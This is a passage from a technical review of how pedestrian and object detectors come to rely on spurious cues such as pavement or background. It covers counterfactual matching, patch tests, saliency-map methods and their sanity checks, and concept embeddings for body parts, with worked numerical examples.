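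Simulators avoid unintended changes because they redraw the scene from a full description. However, a detector may respond to a cue differently in rendered images than in photographs. Some newer tools try to combine real footage with this kind of control. *HelloWorld* (2026) inserts events into recorded drives, such as a pedestrian stepping out from in front of a parked bus, while preserving the road and the car's path. *OmniSCS* (2026) reconstructs a recorded scene so that users can move or turn the vehicles in it. It reports that two earlier reconstruction methods produced blurry images and two generative methods failed to keep the scene consistent, though these are comparisons with its own competitors.

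### Matching instead of editing

In *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) looked for similar pedestrians in images they already had, because they considered it too expensive to create enough new scenes, even in a simulator. Their 7,394 images came from the CARLA simulator, which takes its pedestrians from a library of 3D figures. They trained a DeepLabV3+ segmentation network on these images and measured its IoU for each of 24,424 pedestrians.

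The network did worst on the pedestrian figures numbered 9 and 23. To test whether the figures themselves were the reason, the researchers compared each with the four on which the network did best. They paired pedestrians who were similar in distance, visibility, number of pixels, box size and horizontal position, and discarded pairs that were not similar enough.

| Figure | IoU gap to the four best, before matching | After matching |
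|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.16 to 0.18 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| 23 | 0.18 to 0.20 | 0.22 to 0.24 |

The gap for figure 9 almost disappeared, so the network probably did badly on it because of the circumstances in which it appeared. More training images of that figure would be unlikely to help much. The gap for figure 23 remained, so the network probably did badly on that figure because of how it looks.

Matching also helped narrow down the problem with figure 9. Pedestrians with this figure had an average IoU of 0.51 if they closely matched a pedestrian with figure 8, one of the best four figures, and 0.39 if they did not. The cause is therefore probably something more common among the pedestrians without a close match.

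The study included only pedestrians whom the network had at least partly found, so it cannot explain complete misses. The pairs could also differ in background and lighting, which were not matched. Rendering the same scenes with figure 23 replaced by another figure would be a more direct test.

### Finding patches that mislead a network

All these tests require someone to suspect a cue beforehand. In *Patch Shortcuts* (2021), Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues developed a way to find candidate cues automatically, even for a network whose inner workings are hidden. They tested it on a ResNet-50 that classified driving images by whether they contained a car, a much simpler task than detection because the network did not have to locate the car.

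The researchers trained a second network, called a BagNet, on the same task and images. A BagNet scores each small patch of the image separately, here 17 by 17 pixels, and averages the scores, which shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the answer "car". The researchers selected patches that scored in the top 1% for "car" but contained no part of a car according to the annotations. Many showed buildings, vegetation or roadside obstacles, including rubbish bins and a kerb.

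To check whether these patches also misled the ResNet-50, they copied each patch to 198 positions, including its original one, in the car-free image it came from. The share of images that the ResNet-50 wrongly labelled "car" rose from 10% to 20%.

| Patch inserted | Average number of positions, out of 198, that produced a false "car" |
|---|---|
| Selected with the BagNet | 20.6 |
| Random patch without a car | 11.9 |
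| Selected patch with its pixels shuffled or averaged | 5.3 to 8.0 |

The last two rows are controls. Shuffling or averaging the pixels destroys what the patch shows but keeps its sharp border, so pasting artifacts probably account for about a quarter to two fifths of the effect. Rosenzweig and colleagues conclude that the content of the patches matters more than their edges. But random patches from the same images were more than half as effective as the selected ones, so much of the effect did not depend on which patches the BagNet selected.

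The position of the patches also affected the ResNet-50. Patches in the lower part of the image misled it most easily, especially on the left, where oncoming cars usually appear, while patches above the road hardly misled it at all. This suggests that it combined local appearance with the expected position of cars. The experiment concerns false alarms, so it doesn't show whether a detector that reports a car in response to a rubbish bin would also miss a real car when no bin is present.

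### Searching for weak subsets

Other methods search ordinary test images for groups of road users whom a detector misses unusually often. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of properties, such as age, clothing colour and occlusion. The image-text model CLIP labels each pedestrian for any property the dataset does not record. A search program then looks for properties, alone or in pairs, that are associated with high error rates.

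CLIP's mistakes can hide a weakness by mixing the groups. Suppose 80% of the people it labels as wearing dark clothes really do, and 90% of the people it labels as wearing bright clothes really do. If the detector misses 20% of the "dark" group and 10% of the "bright" group, its true miss rate for people in dark clothes is

(0.20 × 0.90 − 0.10 × 0.20) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.23

The researchers estimated CLIP's accuracy by checking 60 images for each label. Their correction assumes that the detector does not fail more often on the people CLIP mislabels, but their experiments show this is not always true. For example, a blurred pedestrian could be difficult for both models.

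The researchers trained and tested a Faster R-CNN on BDD100k and excluded very small pedestrians from the analysis. The worst of the five leading subsets contained 14% of the remaining pedestrians and had a corrected error rate of 22%, compared with about 6% overall. Occlusion, clothing colour and skin colour recurred in the subsets for this detector and for a segmentation network tested on Cityscapes. These are correlations, and the search did not match people on distance or lighting.

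A fixed list also limits what the search can find. In *GH-ESD* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues use a language model to write full phrases describing possible weaknesses, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person or a skip that looks like a truck. A vision-language model scores how well each object fits a phrase, and the method keeps the phrase if errors are more common among objects that fit it better.

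Zhang and colleagues tested the method on known errors of several detectors, which experts had sorted into 21 groups. On average, 73% of the ten objects that the method ranked highest for a group belonged to it, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. However, they had replaced all errors outside these groups with correct answers, which makes the search easier than it would be on a new detector. Used alone, phrases based on general knowledge reached 62% and phrases derived from the dataset reached 21%. The low score for dataset phrases may be a serious weakness, because shortcuts often come from peculiarities of a dataset. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee a complete list.

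Generated images can supply examples of cases that are rare in the test data. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) created 5,453 aerial images with varied scenes, seasons and weather. Three types of vehicle detector tended to do worst on urban and industrial scenes in both the generated and the real images. Adding a few thousand real images of these scene types to the training data improved AP by up to 13%. But the researchers compared groups of different images rather than two versions of the same image. Urban scenes may also contain more shadows and tightly parked cars, so the results show which scenes are difficult but not which cue causes the errors.

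The images a detector handles poorly can suggest which cue to test by editing. If a detector often misses people in dark coats, a tester can recolour the coats in a brighter colour in both daytime and night-time images, and redraw them in their original colour as a control. If the detector then finds many more people at night but hardly any more by day, the likely problem is low contrast in the dark rather than a general reliance on bright clothing.

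## Can a heat map show what a detector relied on?

An edit test only covers a cue that someone has already thought of. An attribution map, or saliency map, is a heat map that scores how much each region of an image contributed to one output, so it might reveal cues that nobody thought to test. If a detector uses pavement to find pedestrians, the pavement should score high, but whether it does depends a good deal on how the map is calculated.

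### One map for each box

Researchers first developed these maps for classifiers, which produce a single set of class scores per image. A detector produces a separate output for each box, so a useful map has to explain one chosen box. Grad-CAM, a popular classifier method, can't do this because it gives each internal feature a single weight for the whole image. On a detector, it highlights every person in the picture, whichever box the tester chose.

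A box's location needs explaining as well as its class. In *ODAM*, Zhao and Chan (2023) found that the class depended mostly on the centre of the object, while the box's coordinates depended on how far the object extended. A detector could recognise a pedestrian by the torso and still use the pavement to place the lower edge of the box.

### D-RISE: hiding random parts of the image

D-RISE, which Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, hides parts of the image and checks whether the detector still produces the same box. It needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. The steps are:

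1. Draw a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16 cells, and keep or hide each cell at random with equal probability. Enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. Repeat this to get about 5,000 masks.
2. Run the detector on the image under each mask.
3. Compare every resulting box *j* with the target box *t*, and use the highest similarity as the weight of that mask.
4. Multiply each mask by its weight and add them all up.

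The similarity and the final map are

s(t, j) = IoU(t, j) × cos(P_t, P_j) × O_j

H = Σ w_i M_i, with w_i = the highest s(t, j) under mask i

Here P is the list of class probabilities for a box, and the cosine is 1 if two lists have the same proportions. O is objectness, the probability that the box contains any object. Some detectors, including Faster R-CNN, don't output a separate objectness score, so D-RISE leaves that factor out for them. D-RISE multiplies the factors, so a box has to match in all of them to count as the same detection.

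Suppose an image has three equally large regions (a pedestrian's body, pavement and sky) and each of three masks hides one of them:

| Hidden region | IoU | Class similarity | Objectness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Pavement | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Body | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

Each region's score is the sum of the weights of the masks that left it visible. The body gets 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17, the pavement 0.81 + 0.03 = 0.84, and the sky 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.39. The order is right, but the sky's score is well above zero even though hiding the sky did almost nothing. This happens because every region gets some weight just by being visible when the detector finds the box.

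D-RISE can also explain a missed pedestrian, because the tester can enter the annotated box as the target. In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, a detector missed a backpack, but the map still highlighted its straps. The detector had apparently responded to useful evidence but lost the object at a later step.

A pedestrian detector with only one class is harder to explain with D-RISE. On CrowdHuman, where every object is a person, the brightest point of the D-RISE map lay inside the right box only 1.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% on COCO. Zhao and Chan attribute this to the class probabilities, which carry less information when there are few classes. If the class probability vector P is a single number, the cosine similarity is always 1 and carries no information. In that case, without an objectness score, D-RISE would count a well-placed box as a match even if the detector had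 almost no confidence in it. Multiplying the similarity score by the box's confidence would probably help.

### ODAM and relevance propagation: tracing a score back

Gradient methods look inside the detector instead. ODAM starts from one number Y that belongs to one box, such as its class score or the position of its left edge. It then calculates the gradient of Y, which is how much Y would change if a feature at a given position changed slightly. If A_k is the grid of values for feature *k*, the map is

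H = ReLU( Σ_k Φ(∂Y/∂A_k) ∘ A_k )

Φ smooths the gradients, ∘ multiplies the two grids position by position, and ReLU sets negative totals to zero. Unlike Grad-CAM, ODAM keeps a separate weight for each position, so it can distinguish one person from another.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also starts from the class score of one box, but divides it up on the way back to the pixels. If neuron *i* contributed z_ij to neuron *j*, whose inputs add up to z_j, it receives the share

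R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

For example, a neuron with a relevance of 6 and inputs of 3 and 1 passes back 4.5 and 1.5. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to current detectors and also split the map by internal feature.

| Method | Access needed | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
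| D-RISE, 5,000 masks | Outputs only | 70 seconds per image (YOLOv3), 170 seconds (Faster R-CNN) |
| ODAM | Features and gradients | About 2 milliseconds per box |
| LRP | All layers, with a rule for each type | Seconds |

The D-RISE times cover all boxes in an image. At 170 seconds per image, 10,000 test images would take about 20 days on one graphics card. ODAM could process a whole test set, but it needs a detector output to start from, and the detector may not produce one for a pedestrian it missed.

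### From a map to a number

The simplest measure of reliance on context is the share of the map that lies outside the object:

outside share = (sum of the map outside the box) / (sum of the whole map)

In the three-mask example, the regions scoring 0.84 and 0.39 account for (0.84 + 0.39) / 2.40, or 51%, of the total score. If the tester first subtracts the lowest score, 0.39, from every region, their share drops to 0.45 / 1.23, or 37%, even though the detector is the same.

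Real maps differ far more. Zhao and Chan applied both methods to the same detector on COCO, using only objects it had located very accurately. On average, 27% of the ODAM map and 83% of the D-RISE map lay outside the box. These percentages therefore mostly reflect the choice of method rather than how much of its evidence the detector takes from context.

Small objects make this worse. Suppose a detector uses only the pixels inside a pedestrian's box, and the heat map has a value of 1 everywhere inside the box and noise of 0.001 everywhere else in a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. For a nearby pedestrian with a box of 200 by 500 pixels, 2% of the map's total value lies outside the box. For the distant pedestrian from the first section, with a box of 20 by 50 pixels, the share outside is 67%.

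Deletion and insertion curves test whether the pixels a heat map scores highest are the ones that matter to the detector. For deletion, the tester replaces pixels with random values, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and plots the detector's confidence. If the map is good, confidence drops quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area is better. ODAM and D-RISE scored almost the same on deletion (72.7 and 73.4), even though their maps differed completely in how much importance they assigned to context. ODAM did better on insertion (50.3 against 43.4).

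These scores also depend on the detector's confidence. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) examines maps for one pedestrian detector on PIE and JAAD, two datasets filmed from moving vehicles, and warns against comparing scores between groups of detections with different confidence. For example, if confidence falls steadily to zero as the first half of the pixels is removed, the area under the curve is 0.225 for a detection that starts at 0.9 and 0.1 for one that starts at 0.4. The smaller area makes the map for the less confident detection appear better, although both curves have the same shape. Dividing by the starting confidence removes this particular problem. The paper also notes that researchers have mostly validated such measures within a single dataset and outside driving, so there is little evidence on whether they remain reliable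 in another city or with another camera.

### Attribution to an empty background

Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Context*, measured the outside share for image classifiers while changing the background. They used five attribution methods and exact object outlines instead of boxes.

When they replaced the background with black or with noise, more than 30% of the attribution still fell on it. They conclude that the methods assign importance to regions that carry no information. Part of this may be blur, since Grad-CAM and similar methods enlarge a coarse grid, which spreads importance past the object's edge. A black background also makes the object's outline very clear, and attribution to the outline can fall partly on the background. Whatever the cause, finding 30% of the attribution outside the object isn't by itself evidence of a shortcut.

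The outside share also responded weakly to changes that affected the classifier. When backgrounds were replaced with ones from random other classes, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 83.8%, but the outside share hardly changed among the images it still classified correctly. The share was about 20% higher in misclassified images, but those heat maps were generated for the wrong answer, which may often have described the background.

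Comparing two models with the same method worked better. A ResNet-50 trained on a much smaller set of images had an outside share above 60%, while the ordinary one's was below 40%. It also lost more accuracy on the random backgrounds, about 20 points compared with 12. A developer could reasonably use the share to compare two versions of a detector, as long as the method and test images stay the same.

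### Would an untrained network give the same map?

A heat map that neatly outlines a pedestrian may not show what the detector relied on, because software that only finds edges would outline the pedestrian too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests, which compare the trained network's map with maps from a network with random weights and from a network trained on shuffled labels. If the map stays the same, it can't be showing what the trained network learned. Several methods in use at the time failed.

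Grad-CAM passed both tests, while Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly depend on the network's higher layers, according to *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a study of segmentation for driving. The study adds that some layers of a large network may contribute very little, so randomising those layers should not change a map much. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the tasks in the original tests confounded the results, so some failures may reflect the tasks more than the methods.

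For detectors, the choice of saliency method may matter less than the choice of detector. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the tests on Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0. EfficientDet-D0 passed with few problems whichever method they used. The results also varied by class, so a pass for cars does not guarantee a pass for pedestrians.

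D-RISE passed a test in which its developers randomized the detector's weights. This shows only that the map depends on the trained model, and the map could still highlight a cue the detector didn't rely on.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The more serious objection is that heat maps may not reveal a spurious cue the tester doesn't already know about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on a planted cue, then checked whether maps revealed it. The cues were a hospital tag on X-rays, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the cue only if adding it to images of other classes switched the model's answer more than 85% of the time.

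For the tag on hand X-rays, researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. Maps of the model that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, but maps of a normal model that ignored it scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a tester could easily conclude that the normal model relied on the tag too. No method reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, even to someone looking for it. Camera traces and the soft edges of pasted pedestrians also lack a distinct shape that would stand out on a map.

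If nobody suspects the tag, the tester may only look at X-rays without it. On those, three of the four methods produced maps for the two models that were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39), so the reliance had some effect on the maps. But two maps that differ don't show which model is defective, and a developer usually has only one model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some methods may reveal unknown cues, but it also compares models with and without the spurious cue.

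Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. No method led people who had not been warned about spurious cues to reject the defective model. People who had been warned still gave it a median rating of 3 out of 5 when they had attribution maps. Only a method that tests for a concept the user names lowered their rating to 2.

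A heat map of the pedestrian on the motorway can't show that the detector relies on pavement, because there is no pavement in the image to highlight. ODAM would also discard any negative evidence from the asphalt, since it keeps only positive totals. To see the reliance on pavement, the tester has to map the pedestrians the detector found on pavement, even though those detections give no cause for concern.

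### The right region with the wrong information

Even a heat map that highlights only the pedestrian can mislead. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backbone's features for one part of an object describe only that part. They trained one simple classifier to predict properties of a part, such as a bird's head, from the features at that part, and another to predict the same properties from the features at the other parts. The difference between the classifiers' average precision measures how specific the features are to their part.

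Some of the similarity is real, since a bird's head and wings are often the same colour. To account for this, the researchers repeated the test with each part processed separately, so no information could pass between them.

| Backbone: DINOv3 | Whole image processed together | Parts processed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.019 | 0.070 |
| Faces | 0.036 | 0.266 |

When the backbone processed the whole image, the wrong part was almost as informative as the right one. All the backbones compared in both ways showed the same pattern. None of the images showed road users, but the pattern comes from large receptive fields, which all modern detectors have.

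This matters most for maps that score positions in a deep feature grid, as ODAM's do. A bright spot on a pedestrian's head means the features stored there were important, but those features may describe the legs or the pavement. D-RISE avoids this problem because it hides pixels before the detector processes the image. LRP traces relevance back to the pixels, so it should be less affected if its rules for dividing relevance are right.

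### From a map to an edit test

Heat maps have nevertheless revealed cues that researchers were not looking for. Petsiuk and colleagues averaged the D-RISE maps of all detected sinks and found high importance above the box. They realised that annotators had left the tap out of the box and that the detector had learned to use it. Averaging reduces noise, which differs between images, but preserves a cue that always sits in the same place relative to the object. Pavement lies beneath almost every pedestrian's feet, so a detector's reliance on it should show up in the same way.

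A heat map can only suggest that a detector relied on a cue, but editing the image can test this. Dreyer and colleagues noticed that dog features contributed to the detection of frisbees. When they inpainted over the dog in one picture, the detector missed the frisbee. However, switching off the dog features inside the detector lowered the frisbee score by only about 6% on average, so the frisbee in that picture may already have been close to the detection threshold. A control edit, such as inpainting a patch of grass instead, would help show whether the miss depended on removing the dog.

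To check whether a detector relies on pavement, a tester could average the heat maps of several hundred detected pedestrians, look for a bright band below the feet, and then replace the pavement in those images. If the band came from noise or blur, replacing the pavement would not affect the detections, and the tester would have lost only a few hours. An averaged map without a band is riskier, because the tester might skip the edit and miss a real reliance on pavement.

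## Do pedestrian detectors use body parts?

Researchers examine a detector's internal features to find out whether it represents a pedestrian's legs as legs, because a heat map that highlights the legs doesn't show this. If some of those features correspond to a head, a torso or a leg, and the detector's output depends on them, its decision is based at least partly on the person.

The detector in the motorway example used the body, which raised the odds of a pedestrian tenfold, but it still rejected the figure because there was no pavement. Showing that a detector uses body parts therefore can't rule out a shortcut, though it can rule out the worse case of a detector that finds pedestrians from their surroundings alone.

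### Finding a leg in the features

Each position in a detector's feature grid holds a list of numbers, one for each channel (or filter) of the layer. NetDissect, an early method described in the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), matched single channels to human concepts. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used a weighted combination of channels instead. The steps are:

1. Collect images in which annotators have marked every pixel that belongs to the concept, such as "leg".
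2. Run the trained network on them without changing it, and record the channels of one layer. Net2Vec keeps only the strongest 0.5% of each channel's responses.
3. Give each channel a weight, add up the weighted responses at each position, and convert the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until these values match the marked pixels.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and count every pixel above 0.5 as "leg".
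5. On new images, compare the predicted pixels with the marked ones by calculating a single IoU for the whole set.

The resulting list of weights is the concept embedding. Suppose a layer has three channels, which respond to vertical edges, cloth and metal, and training has given them weights of 2, 2 and −3, plus a constant of −2 (Net2Vec itself has no constant, but a later version does):

| Position | Edges | Cloth | Metal | Weighted sum | Value | Predicted leg? | Marked as leg? |
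|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thigh | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.86 | Yes | Yes |
| Shin | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| Ankle | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.40 | No | Yes |
| Hanging banner | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.71 | Yes | No |
| Lamp post | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | −2.4 | 0.08 | No | No |

The predicted and marked areas share two positions and together cover four, so the IoU is 0.5. Real channels seldom have such clear meanings. Fong and Vedaldi found that one channel often helps encode several concepts, and that combinations of channels outperformed the best single channel on average, by up to four times for some colours.

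Concept activation vectors (CAVs) need less labelling. Annotators only sort images by whether they contain the concept, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two groups using the layer's output. The classifier's weights form the vector. But if the images with legs also show more pavement, the classifier can use the pavement instead of the legs. Net2Vec at least penalises a model for marking pavement as leg, although the features at the leg's position may already contain information about the pavement around it.

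### Are body parts readable at every size?

Net2Vec's original settings worked badly for object parts, with an average IoU below 0.05. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, notes that a mask covering the whole image would score as well. Schwalbe improved the training procedure and applied it to two classifiers and Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects. The labels came from COCO's existing annotations of people's joints, with lines drawn between joints to mark arms and legs.

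The embeddings related to one another in sensible ways. "Hand" resembled "arm", "leg" resembled "foot", and "eye" differed most from the others. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, later measured how well such embeddings located body parts in two detectors:

| IoU at the best threshold | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
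| Eye | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Arm | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Leg | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Ankle | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Wrist | 0.18 | 0.15 |

These low values don't mean that the detectors fail to represent most legs. A line between two joints is only a rough outline of a leg, and the feature grid is coarse.

Schwalbe sorted people by size to check whether a network represents near and distant people differently. An embedding trained on all sizes worked about equally well on each, after accounting for IoU's larger penalty for errors on small objects. Embeddings trained on only one size sometimes did worse even on that size. In the best layers, their cosine similarity to the embedding for all sizes was above 0.7, and the embedding for distant people deviated most. Schwalbe concludes that the networks represent body parts mostly independently of size.

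However, the "far" group consisted of people who filled 20% to 38% of the image's height, or 80 to 152 pixels in an image 400 pixels high. Schwalbe left out anyone smaller. The distant pedestrian from the first section is 50 pixels high. Each grid position in Faster R-CNN covers about 16 by 16 pixels, so that person spans about three positions from head to foot, too few for an ankle to have its own.

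### Does another training run find the same leg?

An embedding is itself the result of training, so a second run could produce a different one. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, trained vectors for "legs", "head" and "torso" 15 times in each of ten layers of three detectors. They measured stability as

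stability = separability × consistency

Separability is how well the vector distinguishes its body part from the others, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between runs. Both have a maximum of 1.

| Stability | One weight per channel, shallowest layer tested | One weight per channel, best layer | Separate weights for every position, best layer |
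|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Vectors with one weight per channel were far more stable, probably because they have fewer weights to learn from the 80 training images per concept. The best layer was near the middle of YOLOv5 and SSD but close to the end of Faster R-CNN, so a tester has to find the best layer for each detector separately. The researchers recommend at least 40 to 60 examples of each concept.

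A stable vector can still be wrong, since it could include pavement in every run. This study also took body parts only from people who appear large in the image, in boxes of at least 20,000 pixels. At the usual pedestrian proportions, a box of that size is about 221 pixels high. With the camera from the distance examples, an adult appears that tall only within about 5.5 m.

### Readable does not mean used

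These results show that a tester can read body parts out of a detector's features, but the detector may not use them. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case of a network that outputs its input unchanged. That output would contain everything needed to find a leg, because people can find the leg in the image. Researchers restrict the readout to a weighted sum partly so that such a network doesn't count as having learned to represent legs. But even when a weighted sum can find the leg, the detector's later layers may not use that information.

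To measure use, testers can calculate how much the person score *Y* would change if the features moved slightly towards the concept. If *v* is the concept vector and *A* the features, this sensitivity is

sensitivity = Σ_k v_k × ∂Y/∂A_k

If we add a fourth channel that responds to pavement to the leg example, the leg vector becomes (2, 2, −3, 0). The table compares it with a second vector that has a weight of 1 for pavement because the training images showed legs on pavement.

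| What raises the person score | Gradient | Sensitivity, clean leg vector | Sensitivity, leg vector with pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges and cloth | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Pavement only | (0, 0, 0, 3) | 0 | 3 |

The second detector does not use legs at all, although a tester could decode them perfectly from its features. When tested with the contaminated vector, it still appears to use legs.

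Schwalbe and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds to test embeddings for more than 50 concepts in seven networks. The embeddings often depended on the background, and some worked worse on road scenes. Training the embeddings on randomised backgrounds can remove the background dependence that comes from the concept images. If an embedding still fails on some backgrounds afterwards, the network's own features may be biased. The study's concepts were whole objects, but legs are even more closely linked to the ground beneath them.

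The result also depends on what is compared. Mikriukov and colleagues calculated how sensitive YOLOv5's class score was to legs, head and torso for 712 boxes. They tested whether noise in the gradient changes the sign of the sensitivity, and it did in at most 9% of cases. Their counts also show that, with separate weights for every position, the sensitivity was positive in only 38% to 51% of cases, depending on the layer, so a stronger signal for a body part lowered the score about as often as it raised it.

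The detector may still use body parts. The researchers trained each vector to separate one body part from the other two, so moving towards "legs" also means moving away from "head" and "torso". A vector that separates legs from lamp posts and pavement would be a better test of whether the detector uses legs.

A gradient also measures only the effect of a tiny change, and a detector that is already 99% confident may not respond to a slightly stronger leg component. Testers could instead remove the leg component from the features and count how many pedestrians the detector no longer finds, then repeat the test with an equally large random component as a control. Dreyer and colleagues did something similar when they switched off dog features in their frisbee test.

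### Surfboards, skis and stop signs

*Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov et al., 2024) combines concept vectors with layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the class score of one box and passes relevance back to the layer that the concept vector comes from. There it keeps only the relevance in the concept's direction and passes that on to the pixels. For example, if a position has a relevance of 3 in one channel and 1 in another, and the concept vector lies entirely along the first channel, only the 3 is passed on. The final map shows where the detector found evidence of that concept for that box.

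The researchers tested SSD and a Faster R-CNN, both trained on COCO. In a deletion test, removing pixels in the order ranked by these maps generally lowered the class score faster than removing them in random order, so the maps reflect something the detectors use.

Motzkus and colleagues then used embeddings for objects that often appear near people in COCO to examine SSD's "person" detections. The maps for "surfboard", "skis" and "stop sign" showed clear positive relevance on those objects. They conclude that the detector used features unnecessary for recognising a person. Of these objects, the stop sign matters most on the road because it stands at junctions, where pedestrians cross.

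This evidence is a few example images, without counts. The maps also show only relevance in the chosen direction, so a surfboard could stand out even if it contributed 1% of the person's score. Elsewhere in the study, Motzkus and colleagues calculate the share of relevance that belongs to a concept. Calculating that share for surfboards over a few hundred people would show whether the effect is large, and inpainting the surfboard would show whether the detection depends on it.

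The researchers also sorted images by how much the detector used "wheel", and images with similar values tended to show wheels of similar size and orientation, on similar vehicles. They suspect that the "wheel" embedding captures particular views of a wheel more than wheels in general. A "leg" embedding could likewise capture the legs of someone walking past the camera and miss those of someone standing still.

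### A rule that legs belong to people

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid used embeddings to check a detector against a rule, "Heads and limbs belong to a person". If the features at some pixel indicate a leg, the detector should also report a person there. Embeddings and detectors give values between 0 and 1 rather than true or false, so the researchers used fuzzy logic, which calculates with such values. In one version, if *a* is the value for a body part and *b* the value for a person,

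rule value = 1 − a + a × b

alarm = 1 − rule value = a × (1 − b)

| | Body part | Person | Rule value | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian found | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Pedestrian missed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Empty pavement | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

To combine several body parts, the rule calculates the value for "leg or arm", for example, as the sum of the two values minus their product. The researchers tested the rule with eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. Once the embeddings exist, the rule needs no annotations, so it could run in a vehicle. In each correct alarm, the detector's features contained a body part, but the detector did not detect a person there.

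The rule found errors, though less reliably than the headline results suggest. The researchers called an image faulty if person pixels the detector had missed filled at least half of some 33-by-33-pixel window. At one setting, the monitor for EfficientDet caught at least 98% of the faulty images, and at least 60% of its alarms were correct. But the published scores imply that nearly 60% of all images were faulty for this detector, so an alarm on every image would have done about as well. At a stricter setting, which is more informative, at least 95% of the alarms were correct, but the monitor caught only about 10% of the faulty images.

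The reverse rule, that a person should have a body part, is more relevant to spurious features. It could expose cases where the detector accepted a bin as a pedestrian because of the pavement. For Mask R-CNN, the monitor ranked a false detection above a correct one about 93% of the time. However, only 1.6% of the boxes were false detections, so the F1 score was 0.25 even at the best setting. The monitor also did badly on very small boxes.

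The researchers inspected the images that broke the main rule most severely. EfficientDet missed people when something covered only a little of the face, which suggests it relied heavily on faces. When an obstacle split a person into separate visible parts, Mask R-CNN drew a box that was too small.

Such rules also build in assumptions about bodies. A stricter rule requiring visible legs would reject someone in a wheelchair with a blanket over their knees.

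### Transformers and features without names

The body-part results above come from convolutional networks. For transformers, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, trained a separate vector for each image and found that the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped in an early layer of DETR. They also note that a network may split a concept into near and distant versions, which a single average vector would hide. If DETR does this with legs, a vector learned from nearby pedestrians could fail on distant ones. *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers* (2026) examines 3D object understanding in several newer relatives of DETR, but does not examine body parts.

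Attention also makes a readout harder to interpret, because the features at a leg's position may partly describe other parts of the body, as in Aniraj and colleagues' experiment.

A detector may also rely on legitimate features that nobody has named. When a pedestrian is 50 pixels high, the best evidence may be a narrow upright outline that widens at the shoulders. A detector that used this outline would fail a test for legs, even though the outline belongs to the person and is not a spurious cue. Researchers can find such features by collecting patterns that a network responds to and naming them afterwards. Mikriukov and colleagues did this to reduce the work of labelling. They inspected 30 patterns from three layers of YOLOv5 and kept one each for legs, head and torso. Some of the rest were repeats from other layers, and others may have been parts of a person that have no everyday name.

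## Which changes to training reduce reliance on background and context?

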